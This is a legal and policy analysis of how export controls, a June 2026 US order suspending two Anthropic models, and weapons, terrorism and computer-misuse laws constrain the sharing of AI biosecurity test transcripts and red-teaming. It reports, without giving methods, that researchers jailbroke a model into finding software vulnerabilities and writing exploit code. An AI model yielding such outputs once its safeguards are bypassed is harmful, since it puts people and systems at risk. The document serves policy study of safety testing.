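Disclosure laws such as California's require developers to reveal some facts about their tests, but American export law limits who may see the underlying material, even inside the developers' own offices. An evaluator in San Francisco may need a government licence to show a test transcript to a Canadian colleague at the next desk. A company that ignores the rules risks substantial civil and criminal penalties.

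Bloomfield and colleagues argued in December 2025 that these rules, meant to stop the spread of biological weapons, may be increasing the danger by obstructing safety tests. How much they obstruct testing depends largely on what the test material describes and on the recipient's nationality.

### Two sets of rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and information with both civilian and military uses. The EAR's term for the information is "technology". DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a Defense Department page that reproduces the official text, defines it as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to perform tasks such as repairing it. Technology can take any form, including a conversation, a diagram or a page that a visitor reads.

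Whether technology needs a licence depends on the item it relates to and the country it is going to. BIS's list of sensitive items includes many pathogens and toxins. *Part 742* extends the licence requirement for these to technology for producing or disposing of them.

Model outputs and scoring guides are the most likely of the four kinds of test material to count as controlled technology, because they may explain how to produce something on the list. A prompt usually contains only a request for such information, although an expert's prompt may include technical details. Results are the least likely to count, because producing a pathogen does not require a model's percentage score. Under BIS's *Part 734*, information that is not technology generally falls outside the EAR altogether. An American evaluator can therefore normally email a score to a foreign colleague, but may need a licence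 to send the transcript that was scored.

Model outputs are hard to classify because they may be wrong. Inaccurate instructions are arguably not "necessary" for producing anything, so they need no licence. But the person best able to check the instructions for mistakes may be a foreign colleague who is not yet allowed to read them.

The second set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), covers military items, including biological agents specifically designed or modified for military use. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the ITAR. The ITAR's equivalent of "technology" is "technical data". *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines this to include information required for the design, development, production, operation or testing of a military item.

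The EAR do not apply to items that the State Department alone controls, so a given output will normally come under one regime or the other. But a single evaluation can easily involve both, because questions about producing a listed pathogen point to the EAR and questions about turning it into a weapon may bring in the ITAR. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even an informal conversation with a foreign national about how a model could help produce a military agent could count as an export. A company that is unsure can ask BIS to classify an item or ask the State Department to rule formally on whether the ITAR apply, but either request adds a step before anyone can share the material.

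### Two colleagues in one office

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, even if the information never leaves the country. Suppose an American biologist at an AI company in San Francisco lets a Canadian colleague read a model's answer on her screen. If the answer contains controlled technology, she has exported it to Canada, although the file has not moved and the two work for the same company. Under the EAR, a person can release technology by letting someone see it, as well as by speaking or writing about it.

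The rule does not apply to US citizens or to foreign nationals with permanent residence in the United States. For everyone else, the export's legal destination depends on nationality, which the two regimes treat differently. Under the EAR, the destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it is every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident, according to the definition of an export reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.50*.

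BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives the example of an Indian who becomes a British citizen. Under the EAR, releasing technology to this person counts as an export to the United Kingdom, even if the person keeps Indian citizenship. Under the ITAR, the same release would be an export to both India and the United Kingdom. An employer that handles ITAR technical data therefore has to ask staff about past as well as current citizenships, which is intrusive in most workplaces.

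Foreign colleagues can still do much of the work, because a release has to reveal the controlled information. A Canadian engineer, for example, could set up the testing software and see the final scores without reading the transcripts. Both regimes also let an evaluator store unclassified transcripts on a server abroad if they are end-to-end encrypted, the encryption is strong enough and the server is not in a listed restricted country. The ITAR rule, in the eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, also requires the intended recipient to be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone else with authorisation.

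Encrypting the material does not avoid any authorisation requirement if a foreign expert needs to read it. Under the EAR, knowingly giving someone the password requires the same authorisation as giving them the technology itself.

### Why confidential results seldom qualify for an exclusion

Neither regime controls all of biology. The EAR exclude "published" information, meaning information the public can obtain "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes information in library books, at open conferences and on public websites. If a model's answer merely repeats a published paper, an evaluator should be free to share it, provided someone has checked that the model added nothing.

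Confidential test results do not meet this condition, and datasets under managed access probably do not either, because they come with restrictions. The exclusion therefore favours openness, even though withholding is often the responsible choice in this field. Two specialists who discuss a hazardous output in private may need a licence, but they would not need one if the output were already on a public website.

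Before publication, authors may send a manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers if they intend the material to become public once a journal accepts it. The 2025 study in Science that tested DNA screening against AI design tools had authors at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. This provision would have covered drafts of the paper, but not any controlled technology in the data and code that the researchers always meant to keep under restricted access.

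Another exclusion covers fundamental research. This is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion applies only to information that the researchers intend to publish, so any results they decide to keep confidential can become subject to the EAR.

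Many outside evaluations contain both published and private material. SecureBio, for example, publishes its findings but keeps some of its questions private. The EAR allow a research sponsor to review a paper before publication, as developers do with SecureBio's reports, if the only purpose is to protect proprietary information the sponsor supplied. SecureBio's findings might therefore qualify as fundamental research while still in draft, but its private questions and unpublished transcripts would not. Someone who has signed a non-disclosure agreement to join a bug bounty has accepted a restriction on publication, and so cannot rely on the fundamental research exclusion until the restriction ends.

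The ITAR have similar exclusions for information in the public domain and for general scientific principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". Outputs that contain the kind of practical know-how measured by the Virology Capabilities Test are unlikely to qualify for either exclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues add that when a model combines public facts into something new, the combination may be controlled even if none of its sources is.

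### An example: one output and four recipients

Suppose an evaluator in Washington has an unpublished output from an unreleased model, and an American expert has confirmed that it contains accurate, controlled information. The evaluator wants further opinions from four people. Three work in the same office: a US citizen, a Canadian, and a Brazilian who is not a permanent US resident. The fourth is a specialist at the UK AI Security Institute in London. How export rules would likely apply to sharing the output with each of them depends on what it describes.

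| Recipient | How to produce one of most listed pathogens and toxins (EAR) | How to produce one of two specially controlled toxins (EAR) | How to produce a military biological agent (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, same office | Not an export | Not an export | Not an export |
| Canadian, same office | Export, but no licence needed | Licence needed | Authorisation needed |
| Brazilian, same office | Licence needed | Licence needed | Authorisation needed |
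| UK AI Security Institute, London | Export, but no licence needed | Licence needed, unless an exception applies | Authorisation needed |

Under both regimes, a transfer between people in the United States is not an export if the recipient is a US person, so sending the output to the US citizen is not an export while both people are in the country. If the same citizen spends the week in London, sending the output there is an ordinary export.

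For the Canadian, the answer depends on the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons among its 43 members, including the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. BIS requires no licence to send the group's members technology for producing most listed pathogens and toxins, but for two toxins it requires a licence for every destination. The ITAR have some exemptions for Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that these do not cover controlled information about biological agents.

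Brazil is not in the Australia Group, so sharing the material with the Brazilian colleague requires a licence in every case. BIS would consider the application individually and refuse it if the transfer would make a material contribution to chemical or biological weapons. It looks at the stated purpose, Brazil's record on weapons and export control, the risk of diversion, and whether the recipient can store the material securely. An evaluator with a credible safety purpose and good security seems to have a reasonable case, but cannot share anything until BIS grants the licence.

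The British institute gets the same treatment as the Canadian one, apart from a possible exception for government bodies. The output remains subject to the EAR abroad, so the evaluator's responsibility may not end when it reaches London. If the institute shows the output to a Brazilian member of its staff, the law may treat this as a "deemed reexport" to Brazil. The regulations exclude some releases of this kind, so the institute would have to check whether an exclusion applied. The two organisations would be sensible to agree beforehand who in London may read the output.

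### Routes for sharing, and their limits

The Australia Group provision is the most useful route under the EAR. Until December 2023, BIS required a licence to send listed pathogens and toxins, or the related technology, even to members of the group. *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023), the BIS rule that ended most of these requirements, reports that the bureau approved about 1,000 such applications in 2021 and denied none. BIS concluded that the transfers were low-risk because the members have effective export controls.

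As a result, the EAR's deemed export rule hinders evaluations less than it first appears to. A developer can usually share EAR-controlled outputs freely with foreign biosecurity specialists who are British, Canadian or from EU member states. The remaining difficulties mostly involve nationals of other countries, the two toxins, and everything under the ITAR.

Government bodies may be able to use License Exception GOV, a standing permission in the EAR. The eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* allows exports to agencies of "cooperating governments" for official use in those governments' territory. Since most transfers to a British agency need no licence anyway, the exception would matter mainly for the two toxins. GOV excludes several groups of items, some by reference to other lists, so an evaluator would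 have to check that the technology was eligible. The exception could be more useful for an agency in Singapore, which counts as a cooperating government but does not belong to the Australia Group.

Another part of GOV covers exports by US agencies. An agency such as CAISI might use it to share test material with a foreign counterpart as part of an official joint programme. The exception does not apply when an agency merely transmits material for someone else, so a company could not use it by giving the agency its transcripts to pass on. The provision for private contractors that support joint programmes with foreign governments is narrower, because it excludes anything controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons. Another provision allows technology transfers that a US government contract calls for. It might help an evaluator working for CAISI, but not one working only for a developer.

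Where no exception applies, an organisation can ask either agency for an authorisation that lasts several years and lets it share specified information with named foreign recipients without a new licence each time. This suits a developer that works with the same specialists on every model, but is less well suited to red-teaming. Nobody knows exactly what a model will produce, and a problem in an unexpected area may call for an expert whom the authorisation does not name.

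The simplest way to avoid deemed exports is to use only US persons. Developers can do this without applying for a license, but they lose access to many of the best specialists in a small field. As a compromise, US persons could read everything first and send foreign colleagues only the outputs that are clearly not controlled. The outputs held back would tend to be the most technical ones, for which a second expert opinion is most valuable.

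### A month for a licence, three weeks for a test

Bloomfield and colleagues say that a first licence from either agency can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish their evaluations within weeks. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took 18 days. If SecureBio had applied for a licence on the first day of the test and waited exactly a month, the licence would have arrived nine days after the model's public release.

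One round of testing may also require more than one application, because it may involve several foreign nationals and both agencies, which each have their own criteria and timetable. If the testers find a weakness, the engineers who repair the safeguards may need to see the same controlled outputs, and some of them may be foreign nationals too.

A developer in this position can delay the model, leave out the foreign experts, reduce the scope of the biological tests or risk breaking the law. Companies that plan ahead can do better by obtaining a long-term authorisation before the next model is ready. The timing problem is therefore worst when an evaluator or specialist is new or a finding is unexpected.

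### The rule on assisting weapons work

The EAR also restrict what US persons do anywhere in the world. Under the eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, US persons need a licence to support anyone's design, development or production of biological weapons. Support includes any service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such work. A BIS rule that took effect in 2021 clarified that licence requirements for US persons' activities apply even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR.

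The rule is plainly meant for people who help a weapons programme, but it might also seem to cover an American tester who persuades a model to describe how someone might modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not count as assisting in the design of a weapon, because testing a model to prevent misuse is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. That seems the better reading, since nobody in a properly contained test is trying to build a weapon, and so there is no weapons work for the tester to assist.

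The wording still leaves room for doubt, because it makes no exception for good intentions and "may assist" is easily met. A cautious lawyer could point out that the transcript might leak, or that the model's answer is itself a kind of design. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that researchers will avoid legitimate work for fear of prison.

The usual ways around the export rules do not work here. Restricting the team to US persons would not help, because the rule covers US persons. No licence exceptions apply to the biological weapons provision. Testers also cannot rely on the exclusion for published information, which the rule applies only to a separate set of restrictions on advanced computer chips. A tester could apply for a licence, but BIS must refuse if the support would make a material contribution to a weapon, and a licence would not protect the tester from criminal laws.

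The chip restrictions also show that BIS can write narrow exclusions. It has exempted clerical staff, most Americans who work for US companies, and federal law enforcement and intelligence operations from them. It could presumably draft something similar for people who test AI models, although a badly drafted exclusion from the biological weapons rules would be much more dangerous than one from the chip rules.

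### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union also control intangible transfers, such as emails, downloads and some telephone calls, generally when the information leaves their territory. Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, sending listed technology electronically to someone outside the Union, or making it available to them online, is an export. The regulation has no general deemed export rule, so a German and a Brazilian in a Berlin office could normally discuss an output without the licence they would need in San Francisco.

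British law is similar, with extra controls for anyone who knows the technology is intended for weapons of mass destruction. Both systems exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Confidential test results are therefore no easier to exempt in Europe than in the United States, but fewer ordinary conversations count as exports in Europe.

British and American export laws overlap when organisations from the two countries test a model together. If the UK AI Security Institute writes a detailed report on a model's answers and sends it to a developer in California, it has to consider British export law. If the developer sends transcripts back, it has to consider American law, which continues to apply to those transcripts in London. Complying with one country's rules does not remove the duty to comply with the other's. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London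 and staff in California, may face both sets of rules even when it shares material only within the company.

### Proposals for reform

Bloomfield and colleagues want both agencies to begin by issuing guidance that explains which licences suit AI evaluations, including long-term ones, and sets up faster reviews with guaranteed response times. BIS would also confirm that good-faith testers do not need a licence under the rule on assisting weapons work.

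They would then create safe harbours, which are matching exceptions in the EAR and the ITAR, so that approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without a licence for each case. They suggest limiting the exceptions to specialists from low-risk countries and requiring staff screening, security procedures, regular audits and records that the government can inspect. Since developers usually test for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks at the same time, the agencies should deal with all of these together.

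OpenAI had made a similar request a few weeks earlier. In a letter of 27 October 2025, its chief global affairs officer asked the White House science office to direct both agencies to grant general authorisations for AI safety work, or to confirm that companies do not need them (Lehane, 2025). Either step would let companies work with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy approval process.

The two proposals differ in how much they would permit. OpenAI's covers all "AI safety work" in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive domains", which could include training and repairing safeguards as well as testing them. The letter does not specify who would vet the staff, which nationalities would qualify or whether anyone would check the records. OpenAI may have had stricter conditions in mind, since the letter is mainly about energy and manufacturing and covers this subject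 only briefly. Taken literally, though, the proposal would leave a great deal to the companies' discretion.

Neither document gives an example of an evaluation that a company delayed, narrowed or abandoned because of export law. Such examples may exist, since companies have little reason to disclose that their tests were incomplete or possibly illegal. OpenAI's decision to raise the matter with the White House is some evidence that the problem is real, but weak evidence of its size, because companies routinely ask for relief from rules that cost them money.

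A safe harbour could also become a loophole. Someone who wanted to pass weapons information to a foreign recipient could call the transfer an evaluation, and a company might label ordinary product development as safety work. Even honest use would give more people access to hazardous outputs. The conditions that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest would reduce these risks, but an approved employee could still betray the organisation.

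Limiting the safe harbour to low-risk countries has a different problem. If "low-risk" means roughly the Australia Group, the EAR exception would achieve little, because most transfers to members already need no licence. If it includes many other countries, the exception would help more specialists, but BIS would no longer individually review transfers that it still thinks are worth reviewing. The ITAR exception would make a bigger difference, since even transfers to close allies now need authorisation. It would also cover the most dangerous material, so it has the strongest case for audits and careful screening.

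The easiest reform to justify seems to be confirming that the rule on assisting weapons work does not apply to good-faith testing. This would remove the threat of prosecution under that rule without letting anyone else see a transcript. BIS would have to define good faith, perhaps by requiring a written test plan and secure storage, so that an amateur seeking weapons designs at home could not claim protection.

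Export law may also encourage companies to test their models. If a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the developer may be responsible for an illegal export, so it has a reason to find out beforehand what the model will reveal. Bloomfield and colleagues want to preserve and even strengthen this incentive. A safe harbour limited to evaluations and repairs would do so, because the company would remain liable for what it released. A general authorisation for everything related to safety would be riskier, since a company might argue that a limited release to customers was a form of testing.

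In mid-August 2026, the rule on assisting weapons work still had no exclusion for AI safety testing. The ITAR's list of activities that are not exports had no such entry in June. Either agency could also help without changing the regulations, by giving a company a long-term authorisation or answering its questions privately, but other evaluators might never hear about it.

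## Are a model's answers, or access to the model, exports too?

An American evaluator who shows a hazardous transcript to a foreign colleague may be exporting it. A foreign user can get the same text by asking a public chatbot the evaluator's question, so the company that runs the chatbot may also be an exporter. In June 2026, the US government treated access itself to two of Anthropic's models as an export, regardless of what the user asked them.

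### The argument that answers are exports

The Law Reform Institute, an American legal policy group, argues in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that export controls can cover a model's answers. It notes that the EAR and the ITAR, the American export rules for dual-use and military items, define controlled information by what someone could do with it, not by who or what wrote it. A working missile schematic therefore falls under the rules whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it.

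Like Bloomfield and colleagues, the institute thinks the exclusions for public information do not cover new combinations of public facts. It adds that a model's answer is not a publication, because the company sends it to one user and not to the public.

The argument also depends on there being an exporter. Under the EAR, that is whoever in the United States has the power to "determine and control" what leaves the country. The user who asks the question is only the recipient. The institute considers the developer the exporter, at least when the developer runs the model itself, because the developer decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. The institute leaves aside open-weight models, which people download and run themselves.

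The last premise is that civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government does not have to prove intent. A developer could be liable even if a user had jailbroken the model. Suppose a public model accurately explains to someone in Brazil how to produce a listed pathogen, in more detail than any published source. If all the premises hold, the developer has made an unlicensed export, even if none of its staff ever see the answer.

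The institute also tested whether models give such answers. It worked with an expert who had analysed items for the State Department's export control office, and asked public models from four leading American developers about several categories of military item. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks, so a determined user could probably get more.

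Outsiders cannot tell whether the test covered biological agents, because the institute withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the rules. The institute calls the results a proof of concept, and nobody built anything to check that the answers were accurate. Accuracy also matters legally, since inaccurate instructions may not be controlled at all.

### Objections

The publication premise seems the easiest to dispute. If anyone with an account can ask the same question, get much the same answer and post it online, the information is arguably as public as a web page. The institute could reply that the public has access to the model but not to the information, which does not exist until someone asks the right question. That reply is stronger for an answer only a specialist could get than for one any student would get. Neither agency has issued authoritative guidance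 on this point or on who the exporter is.

The practical objections are more serious. Classifying one piece of information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misrepresent. A chatbot cannot do this reliably in the seconds before it answers. A company also cannot block every subject the two regimes cover, since these include much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing. The institute accepts these objections, and wants the agencies to be strict about the most sensitive technologies and more flexible about the rest, and to consider what foreign models already provide.

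Hazardous biology would be a natural candidate for strict treatment, and developers already filter it for safety reasons. But their filters screen for dangerous content regardless of the user's nationality, and developers relax them for vetted scientists. On the institute's reasoning, a detailed answer from OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind about a listed pathogen might need a licence if sent to an approved laboratory in Brazil, but usually not if sent to one in Britain.

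### Technology control plans

Companies can manage the risk more easily among their own staff, because they know who their employees are. But the risk from internal use may also be greater, since unreleased models can be more capable than public ones and may lack safeguards. Foreign nationals make up a substantial share of the American AI workforce in key technical fields. If one of them gets a controlled answer from an internal model, the company may have made a deemed export.

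The institute recommends technology control plans, which universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already use to keep controlled information from unauthorised people. An AI company's plan would include logs of all internal conversations with the model, staff screening, computer and building security, training in export law and regular audits.

In a biological evaluation, such a plan might let only US persons use the version without safeguards to ask about listed pathogens, while foreign colleagues worked with the filters on. It would not replace a licence for a foreign expert who needed to read the unfiltered answers. The logs would also gather the most hazardous transcripts in one place, which the company would then have to protect.

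### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, as the later 5.2 pair did. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went only to trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any "'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that this included its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer said the company had 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, it switched both models off for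 everyone, including Americans.

The government was concerned about hacking rather than biology. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and gotten it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

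Britain asked for an exemption within days. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, cited a source close to the president who said there was "zero chance" of one. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to get access. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

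Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Fable became publicly available again the next day.

### Why lawyers called the theory new

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, had taken a different view of remote access. It said that using cloud software was not an export if the customer did not receive the source code or underlying technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that companies had relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website. The firm also notes that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress at the end of June, would give BIS authority over remote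 access. The bill's supporters presumably thought that BIS did not clearly have that authority.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether answering a prompt "releases" the model. A user sees the answer but never the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The government might argue that a foreign company can ask a model enough questions to train a copy of it, a process called distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet giving object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive on the wording of the rules, but copying a model's abilities through distillation may be more practical than recovering a program through reverse engineering.

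Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a provision of the EAR lets BIS require a licence by letter when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for the second ground in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person in the world. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judging the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

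In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out of the voluntary federal review that Executive Order 14409 set up.

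The courts may never decide whether he is right. Legion LegalTech, a California company with software developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) and TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* report that it argued the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models. A week later the government lifted the controls. The suit does not appear to have produced a ruling by early December, and a judge could decide that there is nothing left to rule on. The government could then use the same theory again without a court having tested it.

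### What a similar order would mean for biological testing

Under the ordinary rules, a Canadian engineer can run a biological evaluation and see the scores as long as she does not read controlled answers. British experts can read most of those answers without a licence. Neither allowance would have helped in June, because the order controlled the model itself, and the engineer would have needed a licence to ask it even questions unrelated to biology. The table applies the two letters to people who commonly take part in biological evaluations.

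| Tester | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign employee of Anthropic | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 only |
| Foreign employee of an American contractor | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5, and for Mythos 5 unless the contractor was on the approved list |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for both models |
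| US citizen at an American contractor | No licence needed, but both models were offline | No licence needed, but only approved organisations had Mythos 5 back |

The clearest documented effect on testing is at UK AISI, which was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web. It had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. In April, AISI was also the only government body outside the United States with access to an earlier Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Whether the June order interrupted any biological work is not public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation kept its access and tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones.

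The rest is inference. The order lasted 18 days, as long as SecureBio's entire evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra. It came after Anthropic had released the models, when most pre-release testing was presumably over. A similar order a few weeks before a release could use up all the time a foreign evaluator had for testing. An American contractor could continue with its US staff, but might lose a foreign virologist who was the only person able to tell whether an answer was dangerous.

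A future order might also last longer. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify foreign users, it could comply with the next order without cutting off its American customers. That would be better for most users, but it would remove much of the commercial pressure to restore access for foreign testers.

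British testers can also lose access without an export order. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that UK AISI did not receive the model before its September release, although comparable American organisations did. This was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic has not explained why. The June controls had ended two months earlier, and UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so export law is at most an indirect explanation.

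The June episode may also make companies warier of sharing what testers find, since the order came after the government received a report of a narrow weakness. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. Its examples come from hacking, but a biological version would also be useful, because a tester could report a minor gap in a filter with less fear of causing a worldwide shutdown.

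Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria for the models that concern it. Evaluators with foreign staff would then know before a test began whether they needed a licence, and could apply in time.

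## What other laws and contracts can expose testers or block sharing?

Export law depends on who receives test material, but other laws can apply to a tester who only keeps it. A developer's terms of service may also forbid the test itself. If an organisation shares a finding with a client, a rival or a government, it could breach a contract, or the finding could later become evidence in court.

### Weapons and terrorism offences

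A red-teamer's files can look much like an attacker's, because the prompts may describe a plot and the answers may include parts of a weapon design. The law distinguishes red-teamers from attackers mainly by purpose, but the four most relevant American and British offences treat purpose differently.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Allowance for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 18 U.S.C. 175 | Making, holding or transferring a biological agent, toxin or delivery system | Knowing, and either for use as a weapon or without a peaceful justification | Protective work, genuine research and other peaceful purposes |
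| US, 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching or distributing information on weapons of mass destruction | Intending a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient intends one | None needed, because honest research lacks the intent |
| UK, Biological Weapons Act 1974 | Making, acquiring or keeping an agent, toxin or means of delivery | No plan to attack anyone required | Protective and other peaceful purposes |
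| UK, Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Collecting, possessing or viewing online information useful to a terrorist | No terrorist purpose required | A reasonable excuse, such as academic research |

Section 175 covers physical things. Govinfo's official text, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for having an agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, and ten years for having one that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Congress added that it did not intend to restrict peaceful research. A transcript is neither an organism nor a toxin, so a test on a computer falls well outside the section's ordinary meaning. The British Act of 1974 uses similar wording and requires the Attorney General's consent for any prosecution.

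Laboratory trials need more care because participants handle real materials and some related offences apply regardless of motive. Anyone who knowingly possesses certain listed agents without the required registration faces up to five years in prison. Knowingly making or holding the smallpox virus carries a sentence of at least 25 years, unless the work is under the authority of the US health secretary. Trial designers therefore have legal as well as safety reasons to use harmless stand-ins.

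Section 842(p) covers information, but the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the person sharing it must either intend it to serve a federal crime of violence or know that the recipient intends to use it for one. An evaluator who sends a transcript to a colleague for a safety test meets neither condition, even if the colleague is planning an attack without the evaluator's knowledge. The EAR rule on US persons is much broader, because support that "may assist" weapons work can be enough to violate it.

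Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* is the most awkward of the four for testers. It covers information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone preparing an act of terrorism, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. In R v G (2009), the House of Lords confined the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation. That excludes a train timetable but almost certainly includes accurate weapons instructions from a model.

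The tester would then need a reasonable excuse. Parliament added examples in 2019, including journalism and academic research. A university virologist fits these easily, while a commercial consultant or an amateur in a bug bounty fits less well, although other excuses can also count. Once a defendant produces evidence of an excuse, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But a harmless motive is not always enough. In R v G, the court rejected the excuse of a defendant who had collected bomb-making information in prison to annoy the staff. A paid evaluator with a written test plan would have a far better excuse, though this is an inference from the wording of the Act.

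*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) mentions no prosecution of a good-faith AI tester in its account of the legal risks. Its 23 authors include specialists in AI testing, security and law. There may still be cases it doesn't cover, because some could have arisen since it was published and a police inquiry that ends without charges may never become public.

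Cases from other fields show that an arrest or criminal charge can do serious harm even without a conviction. In 2008 British police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a student at the University of Nottingham, over an al-Qaeda manual he had downloaded for his research from a US government website. They held him for about a week, released him without charge and later paid him £20,000. In 2019 two security testers spent a night in jail in Iowa after breaking into a courthouse that the state court system had hired them to test. The county, which owned the building, had not agreed to the test, and prosecutors took months to drop the charges.

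The usual precaution is to keep a written test plan, a letter of authorisation and a record of who has seen the material. The letter has to come from someone with the power to give permission, as the Iowa testers discovered. An AI company that promises not to sue a tester still cannot waive the criminal law.

### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

Outside testers are far more likely to lose an account than to go to prison. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed weaknesses in their models. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied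 existing work. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

A suspension can end a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account. Biology testers are probably more likely than most to be suspended, because developers designed their monitoring to catch the kind of prompts these testers use. OpenAI switched off account bans for the UK AI Security Institute, but an uninvited tester cannot expect a developer to do the same.

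A developer could also sue a tester under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and also allows criminal prosecution. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in Van Buren v. United States (2021), holding that people do not break it merely by using legitimate access for an improper purpose. A tester with a valid account who asks forbidden questions therefore seems fairly safe from a hacking charge, though the court left open whether a contract can put parts of a system off limits. A tester who opens a new account after a ban is in a much weaker position.

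Testers might also face claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, though it is doubtful that a jailbreak does this. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office rejected researchers' request for an exemption for studies of bias in AI models. It reasoned largely that their difficulties came from the companies' terms and account controls, which an exemption would not change.

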